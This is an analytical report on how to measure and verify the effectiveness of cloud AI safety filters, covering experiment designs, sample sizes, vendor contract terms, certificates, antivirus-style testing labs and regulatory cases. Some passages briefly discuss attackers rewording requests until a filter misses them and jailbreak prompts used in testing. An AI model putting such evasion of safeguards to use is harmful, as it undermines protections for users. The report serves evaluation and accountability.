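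The result may not apply to AI chatbots, since SafeChat mainly screens messages between people. Those messages don't pass through a model that might refuse to relay an insult, so the filter has more harm to prevent than it would in a chatbot.

An earlier DoorDash system is closer to a cloud safety service. It checks a support chatbot's answers to couriers against the company's help articles. If an answer isn't similar enough to the articles, a language model judges whether the articles support it and whether the answer follows company policy. *Path to high-quality LLM-based Dasher support automation* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the system cut hallucinations by 90% and potentially severe compliance problems by 99%.

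Jia and colleagues don't explain how they measured either figure. If DoorDash counted hallucinations with the same language model that blocks them, a large fall was nearly guaranteed, because the count would leave out any hallucination the model missed. DoorDash staff read random samples of conversations, which could provide an independent count, but Jia and colleagues don't say that the 90% came from this review.

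### What incident databases leave out

Two public collections track harm from AI: the AI Incident Database, which accepts reports from anyone, and a monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, which gathers cases from the news. Both rely heavily on news articles, so they can seldom record which safeguards were running. They can't show whether safety services prevent incidents, partly because nobody reports the applications in which nothing went wrong. A deployer can still use them to list the kinds of harm that its policy and test cases should cover.

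Even if a researcher found out which safeguards were running in every recorded case, the applications missing from the records would still matter. In an example from cyber insurance, FF News reports that 60% of the businesses hit by Akira, a ransomware group, had a leading product for detecting intruders on their computers. Whether that means the products failed depends on how many businesses had one in the first place.

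| Share of all businesses with the product | Risk of attack with the product, compared with businesses without it |
|---|---|
| 90% | One sixth as high |
| 60% | The same |
| 30% | 3.5 times as high |

Even the companies running AI applications may not know what share of them run without a filter. AWS publishes instructions for building a system that detects when a company's own software calls a model without Guardrails. A company that needs such alerts can't report that share to an outside database.

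Trends in these databases are hard to interpret too. The number of recorded cases can rise because more people use AI or because journalists become more interested in it, even if each conversation becomes safer.

### Four ways to measure the effect

A deployer, or a provider working with several deployers, could answer the question with one of four designs.

| Design | What it compares | Main bias | Ethical limit |
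|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised holdout | Customers assigned by chance to have the service act or not | A blocked user may try again from an account in the other group | Some customers go without protection |
| Staged rollout | Shops or regions that switch the service on at different dates | Regions differ, and other changes may arrive on the same dates | Some regions have to wait |
| Threshold comparison | Messages that score just above and just below the threshold | The result covers only borderline messages | No one loses protection, but the deployer must link private messages to later harm |
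| Before and after | The same application before and after the change | Anything else that changed, including luck | A wrong conclusion may leave customers relying on a useless service |

The randomised holdout gives the clearest answer because chance makes the protected and unprotected groups alike. The retailer from the earlier examples should assign each customer to a group, not each message, or a blocked attacker could try again until a message lands in the unprotected group. It also has to look for incidents the same way in both groups. If staff mainly find problems by reading blocked messages, they will find more of them among the protected customers. The people who decide whether something counts as an incident shouldn't know which group it came from.

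The obvious objection to a holdout is that it leaves some people unprotected. Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022) add, in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, that attackers could exploit the random assignment to post harmful material. Leaving people unprotected is less of a concern when a service is new, because no customer has the new protection during the silent run that providers recommend, and a holdout at that stage would give it to some of them. The retailer can also leave the worst categories, such as threats of violence, out of the experiment and block them for everyone.

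A staged rollout is easier to justify, since every region eventually gets the service. The retailer should choose the order of regions at random. If managers begin with the regions that have the most trouble, the early and late regions will differ before the service is switched on.

Before-and-after figures are the easiest to produce and to get wrong. Suppose the retailer has ten incidents in an average month. By chance alone, it would have 17 or more in about one month out of 37. If a month like that persuades managers to buy a safety service and the next month brings the usual ten, incidents will have fallen by 41% even if the service does nothing. Tracking a similar application without the service would help, because changes that affect both would appear in both sets of figures.

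### How many conversations a test needs

Serious incidents are rare, so a test needs a lot of traffic. Let *p* be the incident rate without the service and *r* the share of incidents that remain when it is on. For rare events, the number of conversations needed in each group is roughly

*n* = 7.85 × (1 + *r*) / (*p* × (1 − *r*)²).

The 7.85 comes from two conventional choices: an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of this size (80% power) and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no effect. For a service that halves incidents, *r* is 0.5 and *n* is about 47/*p*.

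| Incident rate without the service | To detect a 20% fall | To detect a halving | To detect a 90% fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per 100,000 conversations | 35 million | 4.7 million | 1.1 million |
| 1 per 10,000 | 3.5 million | 470,000 | 110,000 |
| 1 per 1,000 | 350,000 | 47,000 | 11,000 |

All the numbers are per group, so the total is twice as large. They are based on the assumption that incidents are unrelated. If a few persistent attackers cause most incidents, the retailer would need more conversations.

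With a million conversations a month and one incident per 100,000, the retailer would need more than nine months to detect that its incident rate had halved. The provider might update its classifiers in that time, and the retailer might replace its model. A small shop with 1,000 messages a day would need about 26 years.

Making the holdout smaller only partly solves the ethical problem, and it makes the test much longer. With an even split, about 47 incidents would occur in the unprotected half, compared with about 24 if those customers had been protected, so the test would lead to about 24 extra incidents. With a holdout of only 5%, the retailer would need about 64 million conversations, which would take more than five years, nearly seven times as long as with an even split. About 3.2 million of those conversations would be unprotected, which would still lead to about 16 extra incidents.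 The smaller holdout would therefore spare about eight people or organisations.

A better approach is to run the service on all conversations but randomise only what happens to those it flags. The service can't change a conversation it doesn't flag, so unflagged conversations add only noise. Suppose the service flags 10,890 of the retailer's conversations a month, as in the earlier example, and blocking them all would prevent five of the ten monthly incidents. The retailer would need about 17,000 flagged conversations in each group, which would take about three months to collect. During that time, about eight more incidents would occur than if every flagged conversation were blocked. The test would also measure harm from wrongful blocks, because the affected customers are among those flagged.

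This design causes less harm but is harder to defend in public, because the retailer would let through messages that its own filter had marked as dangerous. It could limit the experiment to mild categories and low-confidence flags, but it would then learn nothing about more serious categories or high-confidence flags.

The other way to shorten a test is to count something more common than incidents, such as harmful answers that reviewers have confirmed. If one conversation in 1,000 contains such an answer, the retailer could collect enough traffic in three days. Reviewers would still have to find the harmful answers among about 94,000 conversations, and the retailer would not know how many of those answers hurt anyone.

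### Facebook's deletion threshold

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues used a threshold comparison to study 412 million public Facebook comments, posted by adults in the United States between June and August 2022. One of the three researchers worked at Meta, Facebook's owner. A Facebook classifier gave each comment a score from 0 to 1 for violence and incitement. Facebook hid comments that scored above one threshold from readers using the default view. It deleted comments that scored above a second, higher threshold and warned the people who had posted them.

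A comment that scores just below the second threshold is nearly the same as one that scores just above it, so comparing what their writers do afterwards is almost like running an experiment. But the score didn't fully determine which comments were deleted, because users could report a comment below the threshold and other systems could prevent the deletion of one above it. The researchers therefore used a method called a fuzzy regression discontinuity, which divides the jump in the outcome at the threshold by the jump in the chance of deletion. For example, if the chance of deletion rises from 20% to 70% and later violations fall by 0.06 per person, the estimated effect of a deletion is 0.06/0.5, or 0.12 fewer violations.

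The main outcome was the number of times that Facebook later hid or deleted comments by the same person or in the same thread.

| Effect of deleting a comment | Later comments hidden or deleted | Later comments posted |
|---|---|---|
| First-time offenders, next 7 days | 0.12 fewer (average just below the threshold: 0.23) | 4.6 fewer (average: 13) |
| First-time offenders, next 28 days | 0.19 fewer | 2.0 fewer, not statistically significant |
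| Threads with up to 20 comments | 0.95 fewer (average: 1.5) | 13.2 fewer (average: 27.7) |
| Threads with more than 20 comments | No significant effect | No significant effect |

Deleting a comment roughly halved first-time offenders' violations in the following week. They also wrote about a third fewer comments, which could explain much of the drop. The results after four weeks are more encouraging, because violations were still clearly lower while any remaining drop in commenting was small and uncertain. In short threads, other people also broke the rules less after a deletion. Hiding a comment had no significant effect on later behaviour.

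These results are the strongest evidence here that an automated filter can change how people behave in a live system, but they do not show that incidents fell. They measure later action by Facebook's own moderation, not harm, so a user who learned to word threats more carefully would look the same as one who stopped making them. They also compare deletion with hiding rather than with doing nothing, so they may understate the full effect of moderation.

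Chatbots also differ from Facebook, where deleting a comment hides it from other people, and its author gets a warning and may be suspended for a repeat offence. A chatbot user who gets a stock refusal often risks nothing by rewording the request, so a block might lead to more attempts. The finding about threads doesn't apply to private chatbot conversations.

Comparing messages just above and just below a score threshold is a method that applies to other services more readily than the results do, but only if their scores are finely graded. Amazon's detect-only scores come in steps, and messages on either side of a step may differ a good deal, so a deployer can't treat them as nearly identical. The deployer could instead randomise the action taken on messages that receive one particular score. Even a perfect threshold comparison leaves out blatant attacks that score far above the threshold,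 which may include the most harmful ones.

### What insurance claims add

Insurers, unlike incident databases, have records of customers who had no incident. Marsh McLennan, an insurance broker and consultancy, used such records to study 12 common security measures. According to Computer Weekly, it matched its claims data with questionnaires that customers in the United States and Canada filled in about their own security. Marsh McLennan (2023) announced that organisations with automated hardening, which applies standard secure settings to servers and other systems, were nearly six times less likely to have a cyber incident.

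That is a correlation, and hardening probably isn't the only cause. A company that automates its security settings is likely to have more security staff and to fix known flaws sooner. The companies also reported their own defences, and some may have listed measures they used only in part. These doubts are stronger for smaller differences. In a later study, Marsh McLennan's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025), organisations that regularly rehearsed their response to a breach were 13% less likely to have a serious incident. Other modest differences between the organisations could explain that gap.

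Email filters are a closer parallel to AI safety services, because they also screen text from strangers before it can do damage. *Ranking Email Security Solutions*, a report by the insurer At-Bay, compares email security products by how often the businesses using them make insurance claims. Based on about 40,000 policies between 2018 and 2022, it found a 53% gap in claim frequency between the best and worst products. Google, which sells email services, hosts a copy of the report on its website.

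A gap of that size could arise between two equally good products. According to At-Bay's *VPNs from Cisco and Citrix Riskiest Products for Ransomware*, businesses with revenue of $100 million to $500 million had more than three times as many email claims as those below $25 million. Suppose 1% of small businesses and 3% of large ones file a claim each year, whichever product they use. If 80% of one product's customers are small and 80% of the other's are large, their claim rates will be 1.4% and 2.6%, and the second product will look almost twice as bad. A fair ranking has to compare businesses of similar size in similar industries.

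At-Bay's figures also show how before-and-after comparisons can mislead. *Performance of email security slips as email-related cyber incidents increase 30%* (2025) again ranked Google Workspace first among email providers, although claims per business using it had more than tripled in a year. Someone who looked only at those businesses might have blamed the product, but email attacks were increasing for other companies too.

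Insurers can have their own products to sell. At-Bay advertises that no customer of its security monitoring service filed a claim for an Akira attack in 2025. How much this shows depends on how many claims those customers would have filed without the service. If the expected number was one, there was a 37% chance of seeing none even if the monitoring did nothing.

A similar study of AI safety services would require insurers to record which service each customer uses and at what settings. It would also need many customers. At-Bay's *2026 InsurSec Report* (2026) draws on more than 100,000 policy years, where one policy year is one business insured for one year. If one deployer in 1,000 filed a claim over a chatbot each year, detecting a halving of that rate would take about 94,000 policy years, split evenly between deployers with and without a service. The data would also miss many incidents,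 because most companies would not file a claim for a loss as small as the 812 dollars Air Canada had to pay.

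## Who outside the provider can check

Researchers, auditors, regulators and competitors can each test part of a provider's claim, but none normally has access to the whole service. The provider keeps the classifier, its update history and the results of internal tests. Outsiders can usually only send text to the service and record its responses.

Even the provider doesn't have all the evidence. AWS promises not to access or use customers' content except to run its services or comply with the law, so an auditor who wanted to know how often Amazon's filter misses attacks in live traffic would have to get the conversations from deployers. Deployers are also in the best position to find out whether a missed attack hurt anyone.

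### What each level of access can verify

| Access | Who usually has it | What it allows someone to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Published documents | Anyone | Which harms, languages and text lengths the service covers, and whether the provider gives a method for its figures |
| Sending queries | Any customer, including a researcher with an account | Detection and false positive rates on the tester's own texts, at one date and setting |
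| The deployer's logs and incident records | The deployer and anyone it lets in | Whether the checks ran, how precise the flags were and, with a controlled comparison, whether incidents fell |
| The provider's test data and update history | The provider, and auditors or regulators who obtain them | Whether an advertised figure is correct, which results the provider left out and when the classifier changed |
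| The classifier and its training data | The provider | Whether the test texts were in the training data, and which kinds of text get past the classifier most easily |

Outsiders can find serious weaknesses by querying a filter, but queries alone can't settle a claim like "up to 88%". Suppose a provider tests a filter in 20 languages, with 100 harmful texts in each, and the filter's true detection rate is 80% in every language. By luck alone, the best of the 20 results would be around 87%. An outsider who repeated only that language's test with new texts would probably get about 80%. The outsider would need all 20 original results to tell whether the filter had got worse, the new texts were harder or the provider had advertised its luckiest result.

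### What the providers let testers publish

Some software contracts contain DeWitt clauses, which forbid customers to publish benchmark results without the seller's consent. The clauses are named after David DeWitt, a computer scientist whose database tests displeased Oracle in the 1980s. An undated forum post, *DeWitt Clause*, quotes an older Google clause that required written consent to publish tests of Cloud Spanner, a database. In May 2026, the terms for Google Maps still required consent, according to ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms.

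The current cloud terms of all three providers are more open.

| | Amazon | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the clause binds | Every customer | Every customer | Customers who sell a competing product |
| Consent needed to publish | No, but tests of beta and preview features are confidential | No, unless the test is for another very large cloud provider | No |
| Details needed to repeat the test | In the publication, and also to AWS | In the publication | To Microsoft, if it asks |
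| Whether a customer may let someone else run the test | Yes, on the same conditions | No | The clause doesn't forbid it |
| Whether the provider may test the customer's products in return | Yes | Yes, if they are publicly available | Yes, if they compete |

A provider's right to test in return doesn't affect a university researcher who sells nothing, but the duty to publish the details can be a problem. AWS requires any disclosure of a benchmark to include "all information necessary to replicate" it. A researcher who keeps the test prompts private, so that vendors can't train on them, would struggle to meet that condition. In some of the tests described earlier, sellers reported scores for Amazon without releasing all their texts. Those sellers may have had separate agreements with AWS, or AWS may not enforce the condition strictly.

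Read literally, Amazon's clause also covers unpublished tests, because a customer who merely performs a benchmark must give AWS the details. If a retailer tests the service on real conversations, those details could include its customers' messages. AWS may never ask for them, but the retailer should agree with AWS in writing, before testing starts, on whether it must share them.

Testers also need to check whether a feature is still in preview, because AWS treats customers' observations about beta and preview features as its own confidential information and allows customers to use them only for internal evaluation. Under these terms, a researcher who found a serious weakness in a preview filter could tell AWS but not the public.

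Under Google's *Service Terms*, a customer may test a service itself "but may not permit a third party to". A retailer that hired a testing firm and let it use the retailer's account could break the terms. The firm could probably avoid this by opening its own account and copying the retailer's settings, since it would then be a customer itself. The restriction on third-party testing appears to be new, because a French version of the terms that was online in November 2025, *Conditions spécifiques des Services*, doesn't include it.

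Microsoft's *Product Terms* (2026) place no benchmark conditions on a researcher who has no competing product. The same clause was already in Microsoft's *For Online Services* in February 2025. But other terms could affect tests that use attacks. Microsoft prohibits customers from disrupting a service by deliberately evading the restrictions in a model's instructions, which is what many jailbreak prompts try to do. It may also run automated classifiers to detect violations and limit a customer's access. A researcher who plans to send thousands of attacks should get written permission first, or Microsoft could cut off the test.

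If a rival vendor publishes a comparison of its own filter with Amazon's, AWS may test the vendor's filter and publish the results, even if the vendor's terms forbid this. Google and Microsoft have similar rights. These rights help buyers, because a provider that thinks a comparison is unfair can respond with data. Google also forbids anyone from testing its services on behalf of another "hyperscale" cloud provider without its consent, so Amazon and Microsoft need Google's permission to commission a comparison that includes its Model Armor.

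Courts don't always uphold such restrictions. In 2003, a New York court barred Network Associates, which made McAfee antivirus software, from telling customers they needed its permission to publish reviews or test results. The court found the wording deceptive. That decision doesn't settle whether the cloud providers' milder conditions are enforceable.

### What certificates show

Vendors often answer questions about testing with a certificate. Three that a buyer may come across cover quite different things.

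| Certificate | What the auditor examines | What it doesn't show |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Whether a company has a working system for managing AI, including risk assessments, assigned responsibilities and internal reviews | How well any particular filter works |
| SOC 2, Type 2 | Whether controls, such as limits on who can change the software, were well designed and operated over a period of months | Whether a change that staff properly approved made the filter better or worse |
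| AIUC-1 | An AI agent's safeguards, including the results of repeated tests by outsiders | How the provider's filter would perform by itself or in another agent |

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI, published in December 2023. AWS announced in November 2024 that it had a certificate covering several services, including Bedrock. The standard requires a company to set objectives and check whether it meets them, but it doesn't set a minimum detection rate. A provider could set a target of detecting 60% of attacks, measure a rate of 62%, and comply. The certificate is evidence that someone is responsible for the provider's filter and reviews its problems. It doesn't help a buyer choose between two filters.

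Independent accountants write SOC 2 reports, which mainly cover security. A Type 1 report covers the design of a company's controls on one date, and a Type 2 report also covers whether the controls operated as designed over time. For example, if a provider's rule is that two engineers must approve every classifier update, the accountants might examine 25 updates and find two approvals for each, but all 25 could still have lowered the detection rate.

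A SOC 2 report could be more informative if the provider adopted a more relevant control, such as a rule against releasing any update that detects less than 80% of a fixed test set or wrongly flags more than 1% of harmless texts. The accountants could then check that the provider ran the test each time and acted on the result. A buyer would still need to know what was in the test set. Providers normally share these reports with customers under a confidentiality agreement, so a deployer can ask to read the controls.

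AIUC-1 comes closest to testing whether the safeguards work. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup that also offers insurance for AI agents, launched it in 2025. It requires outside testers to attack the agent at least every three months. An insurer has a reason to want honest tests because it pays for covered losses, but it also benefits when more companies want certificates. The certificate applies to the whole agent, including its model, instructions and filters. If a certified shop agent uses Azure's filter, the certificate is therefore little evidence of what the filter contributed, since the model might have refused every attack by itself.

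### What antivirus testing can offer

Buyers of antivirus software had a similar problem, because every vendor advertised high detection rates and few customers could safely collect viruses to check those rates. Specialised laboratories now run these tests, including AV-TEST in Germany, AV-Comparatives in Austria and SE Labs in Britain.

Vendors pay much of the cost of testing, usually through participation fees, but the laboratory chooses the samples. It collects recent malicious files and web addresses and confirms that they are harmful. It also runs each product on harmless files, and AV-Comparatives lowers a product's award if it raises too many false alarms. Vendors can examine the samples their products missed and argue that a file was harmless or that the laboratory made a mistake.

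The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), whose members include vendors and laboratories, has had a standard for such tests since 2018. A laboratory that follows it tells vendors about the test in advance, publishes a plan and lets them comment. AMTSO then reports whether the test complied. It doesn't vouch for the scores, so a test can comply and still use samples that matter little to a particular buyer.

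In 2017, the security company CrowdStrike sued to stop the testing firm NSS Labs from publishing a test of its product, but the court refused and NSS Labs published the results. In a 2019 settlement, NSS Labs withdrew them and acknowledged that it hadn't configured the product properly. Cloud providers could raise the same objection about configuration when rivals test their filters. A laboratory could reduce the risk of such disputes by testing each service at the settings its provider recommends, and again at settings that give every service the same false positive rate.

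The other dispute, in 2015, was about a vendor's conduct. AV-Comparatives, AV-TEST and the testing organisation Virus Bulletin withdrew awards from the Chinese company Qihoo 360 because it had submitted versions of its product with another company's detection engine switched on, although that engine was off by default for most users. A cloud provider could treat testers differently from other customers without submitting a special version, because it can see which account each query comes from. Laboratories should therefore buy access through ordinary accounts that the provider can't easily link to them.

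Deciding what counts as harmful text is harder than deciding what counts as malware. A laboratory can run a suspicious file on a spare computer and see whether it steals passwords, but no similar experiment can show whether an insult or a question about explosives is harmful. When DKnownAI relabelled its test items, every product's detection rate changed by 11 to 14 points. A laboratory could publish its labelling rules and keep only items on which several people agree, as BELLS-O did, but its test would then leave out the borderline cases that cause many wrongful blocks.

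The method of payment might not carry over either. If Amazon and Microsoft paid a laboratory to compare all three services, Google could argue that the laboratory was working on behalf of hyperscale rivals and therefore needed Google's consent. Funding from deployers, insurers or governments would avoid that problem. The rule about publishing details is easier to meet. The laboratory can keep its samples secret until the test is over, then release them with the results and collect new ones for the next round.

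### Laws against unsupported claims

Regulators can demand internal evidence that researchers can't get. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, requires advertisers to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it. The FTC can therefore act against a provider that advertises an accuracy figure without proper testing, and it doesn't have to prove the true figure first.

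Of the FTC's cases, *Workado* is the closest to one about a safety service, because the product was a text classifier. Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The company had built the tool mainly with academic writing, and according to the FTC, independent testing found it was 53% accurate on general text. That is little better than guessing if half the texts were AI-written. In August 2025, the FTC approved a final order that bars Workado from making claims about the tool's effectiveness without reliable evidence.

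In 2024, the FTC brought a case against Evolv Technologies, which had advertised that its AI scanners, used in schools, could detect weapons while ignoring harmless items. The FTC alleged that the scanners missed some weapons, including a knife that a student later used in a stabbing, and raised alarms over ordinary school supplies. The settlement barred Evolv from making unsupported claims and allowed some schools to cancel their contracts.

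The Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies in September 2024. Pieces sold hospitals a tool that summarises patients' records, and it advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. The attorney general alleged that the figure was probably inaccurate, and Pieces denied wrongdoing. By the rule of three, a company would have to review about 300,000 summaries and find no severe hallucinations to support such a claim at 95% confidence. The settlement imposed no fine, but it requires Pieces either to explain what its accuracy measures mean and how it calculates them, or to hire an independent auditor to support its claims.

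In 2012, the FTC settled with five sellers of replacement windows over their energy-savings claims and barred them from promising savings of "up to" a given amount unless nearly all customers would get that amount. Under that standard, a provider could advertise a filter as blocking "up to 88%" of harmful content only if it blocked about 88% for nearly every deployer. But the orders bind only the window sellers, and the FTC was concerned with how homeowners understood the phrase. A court might expect a company that buys cloud software to be more sceptical.

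None of these cases involved a safety service from Amazon, Microsoft or Google, so they show only what regulators could do about such services. A rival vendor that loses sales to a false advertisement can also sue under the Lanham Act, a federal law, and demand the provider's test records during the case. A deployer that bought a disappointing filter can't sue under it, as the US Supreme Court explained in *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2014), and would have to rely on its contract or state law.

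### The EU's rules and US state audit laws

Article 25 of the EU AI Act requires the company responsible for a "high-risk" AI system and the suppliers of its components to have a written agreement. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the company needs to comply with the Act. This duty applies only to high-risk systems, which include AI that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a place at school.

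The EU AI Act's use of the word "provider" can confuse buyers. If a bank builds a high-risk system to assess loan applicants, the bank is the provider, and the cloud company that sells it a filter is a supplier. The bank could use Article 25 to ask for error rates, known weaknesses and notice of changes. The article also protects trade secrets, so the bank can't necessarily demand the classifier or its training data. The owner of an ordinary shop chatbot has no such right, because the chatbot is not high-risk.

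The rules for most high-risk systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A bank should check the amended text for the date that applies to its system. Whatever the date, its contract should require the provider to supply the information the bank needs.

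The EU's new product liability directive, a separate law, may give injured people a way to get evidence. It covers software and components in products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Someone who suffers an injury or certain other kinds of damage can sue the maker of a defective component, and a court can order the maker to disclose evidence. A safety service built into a product could count as a component, though courts have yet to decide this. The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, such as the fare difference in the Air Canada case.

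US state laws on AI audits and safety plans apply to developers of the most powerful models, not to sellers of safety services. California's SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its strictest duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. It addresses catastrophic risks, such as an event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), an Illinois law signed in July 2026 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

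A content filter is normally far too small to fall under these laws on its own. An auditor might examine the filters a developer uses to stop its own model from helping someone build a weapon, but that wouldn't show whether a filter the company sells to shops can catch threats or leaked addresses.

### The case for secrecy

Providers have good reasons to keep some information private. Attackers could use a list of messages that a filter misses, and the provider may need months to fix the weakness. An attacker with a copy of the classifier could test millions of rewordings without anyone noticing. Test data can contain customers' private messages, and vendors can train on a test set if it is public.

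These reasons apply to examples and classifiers much more than to summary figures. If a provider disclosed that a filter detects 78% of harmful texts in a described dataset, wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones and was last updated in May, buyers would gain a lot and attackers little. AWS has published a detection rate and a balanced accuracy for its newer filters, which suggests that it sees no great danger in releasing such figures.

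Secrecy also gives limited protection, because attackers can open accounts too. If a filter catches 90% of the rewordings of a harmful request and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries 22 times has about a 90% chance of getting at least one through. Real attempts are not independent, so some attackers would need more tries, but they can make them without the provider's documents. Qwen3Guard, the filter that did best on harmful requests in BELLS-O, is free for anyone to download and study.

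When information is dangerous to publish, providers can follow a practice from software security, where researchers commonly report a flaw privately and publish it after a fixed period, often 90 days, so the company has time to fix it. Providers can also show the attacks their services missed to an auditor who agrees to keep them confidential. The auditor could then publish the miss rates and describe the types of attack that got through, without including any that still work.

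### What a deployer can ask for

Large customers can sometimes negotiate terms that the providers' standard contracts lack. The most useful requests cover test data, notice of changes, logs and the right to test and publish.

The deployer can ask for the test results behind any figure in the provider's advertising, in enough detail to answer the seven questions to ask about a vendor's figures. If the provider won't release the test texts, it could run the deployer's own test set in front of an auditor or let the auditor inspect the original test.

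**Notice of changes.** Under standard terms, customers get little warning when a filter starts to behave differently. AWS promises "reasonable efforts" to give notice of scheduled maintenance, but not to report how an update affects accuracy. Microsoft gives Azure customers 12 months' notice before it removes a material feature, with exceptions for security, legal and performance reasons. That promise wouldn't cover a filter that remains available but detects half as much as before. Google and Microsoft can change preview features without notice, and Microsoft's groundedness and personal data checks are still in preview.

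A better clause would require the provider to give 30 days' notice of any classifier update, with error rates on a fixed test set before and after the change. The deployer could also ask to keep the old version for those 30 days, to give it time to repeat its own test. Urgent fixes need an exception, because a provider shouldn't have to wait a month to block a new attack. The provider could report those fixes within a few days of making them.

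For each check, the deployer needs a log of the time, the score, the threshold, the classifier version and whether the check finished. Without the version, the deployer can't tell whether a sudden rise in flags came from its customers or from a classifier update. The contract should also let the deployer export the logs and share them with an auditor after removing personal data.

The deployer should ask for the right to test the service and publish the results. This should include permission to hire an outside tester, which Google's standard terms appear to forbid, and to send attacks without losing its account. The deployer should also ask AWS to confirm that private tests don't oblige the deployer to hand over customers' messages. For published tests, the parties could agree that an independent auditor holds any prompts too dangerous or too private to release.

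Microsoft promises to defend customers against some copyright claims over what its models write, but only if the customer hasn't disabled the content filters. A deployer that turns the filters off for a random group of users, as a holdout experiment, could therefore lose that protection for the answers those users receive. The deployer should ask Microsoft to keep the protection in place for an agreed experiment, or leave the built-in filters on and test only an additional one.

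The deployer can also ask for compensation if the service performs badly. AWS's standard terms let customers request credit for charges during periods when a service was unavailable, but a filter that answers every query counts as available even if it misses every attack. The contract could instead let the deployer leave without penalty if error rates on an agreed test set exceed a fixed limit. Microsoft's terms make the customer solely responsible for any application it builds, so the right to leave may be easier to get than payment for harm.

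A small shop is unlikely to get any of these changes. It can still ask the provider's support team for the false positive rate behind an advertised figure, and keep the written answer. It can also split the cost of a test with other shops through a trade association or an insurer.
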